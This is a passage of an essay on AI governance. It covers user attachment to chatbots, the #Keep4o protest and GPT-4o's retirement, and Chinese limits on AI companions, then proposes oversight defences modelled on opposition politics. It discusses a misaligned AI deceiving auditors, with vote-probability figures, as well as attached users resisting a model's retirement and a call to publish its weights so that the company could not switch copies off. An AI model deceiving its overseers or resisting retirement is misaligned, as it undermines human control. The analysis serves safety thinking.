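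*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a larger study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined Reddit posts before and after major chatbot updates. On the ChatGPT forum, the share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% after the switch to GPT-5. Some of those users may simply have thought the new model was worse.

Naito argues that users' attachment to a model can make later safety changes harder to make, for political or commercial reasons. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's similar warning that an emotionally responsive model can lead users to oppose its retirement. This could happen even if the model had no aims of its own. Lai attributes the #Keep4o protest to users' attachment and dependence, and to their anger at losing their choice of model.

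The protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT but did not prevent it. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and it retired the model on 13 February despite a user revolt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some supporters were still campaigning in October, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Publishing them would let other people run copies that the company could not switch off.

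The Chinese government limited users' relationships with AI companions. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that rules in effect from 15 July 2026 banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence". At least two major platforms removed the companions that users had created, according to 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026). Users complained and some sued, but by mid-August the platforms had not responded publicly.

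In both countries, human institutions kept the power to withdraw a popular AI system. But OpenAI's first attempt to do so shows that a company can back down when its customers object, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that tens of millions of people report using AI companions.

### Defences that opposition history suggests

Opposition parties with strong activists are harder to co-opt because members can desert or replace a leader who makes a deal. Public bodies could apply the same principle to officials who give an AI system more authority, by having them answer to people who can overrule them and who do not rely on that system for advice. The drawback is that these overseers could block useful AI projects, just as activists can block deals that would help their party.

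The number of people a misaligned AI would have to win over also matters. In Peru, Montesinos could do without any single legislator's support, but any large television channel could expose him. Suppose five auditors examine an AI system, and it has a 30% chance of misleading each of them. If they decide by majority vote, it has about a 16% chance of passing when it should fail. If approval must be unanimous, the chance falls to about 0.2%. These figures assume the auditors judge independently. If all five relied on the same AI adviser, one successful deception might mislead them all.

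Requiring officials to declare what they receive from AI companies and AI-run services, as many already do with gifts, would make hidden deals harder. Telling people they are talking to an AI seems to help much less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot. It moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI. The effect fell to 6.3 points when the researchers also disclosed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions.

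Nobody could write such a notice for an AI whose aims were unknown even to its makers. A register of benefits would still be useful, because it records what an official received and can be kept without knowing why the official received it.

Independent funding helped Mexican towns defy the PRI, and it could give public bodies similar freedom. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Its main aim is to prevent coups by human leaders, but using several providers would also make a ministry less dependent on any one system. Ministries could keep enough trained staff to do essential work without AI, and auditors could get their funding from sources other than the companies they examine. Having several providers would offer less protection if their systems shared a flaw.

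Companies should retire models carefully because users become attached to them. Naito recommends gradual changes, clear notice and a short period in which users can choose between the old model and the new one. OpenAI's two attempts are consistent with this advice, since it reversed the abrupt change in August 2025 but completed the one it had announced in advance in 2026. But most users had moved to newer models by then, so the notice may have made little difference.
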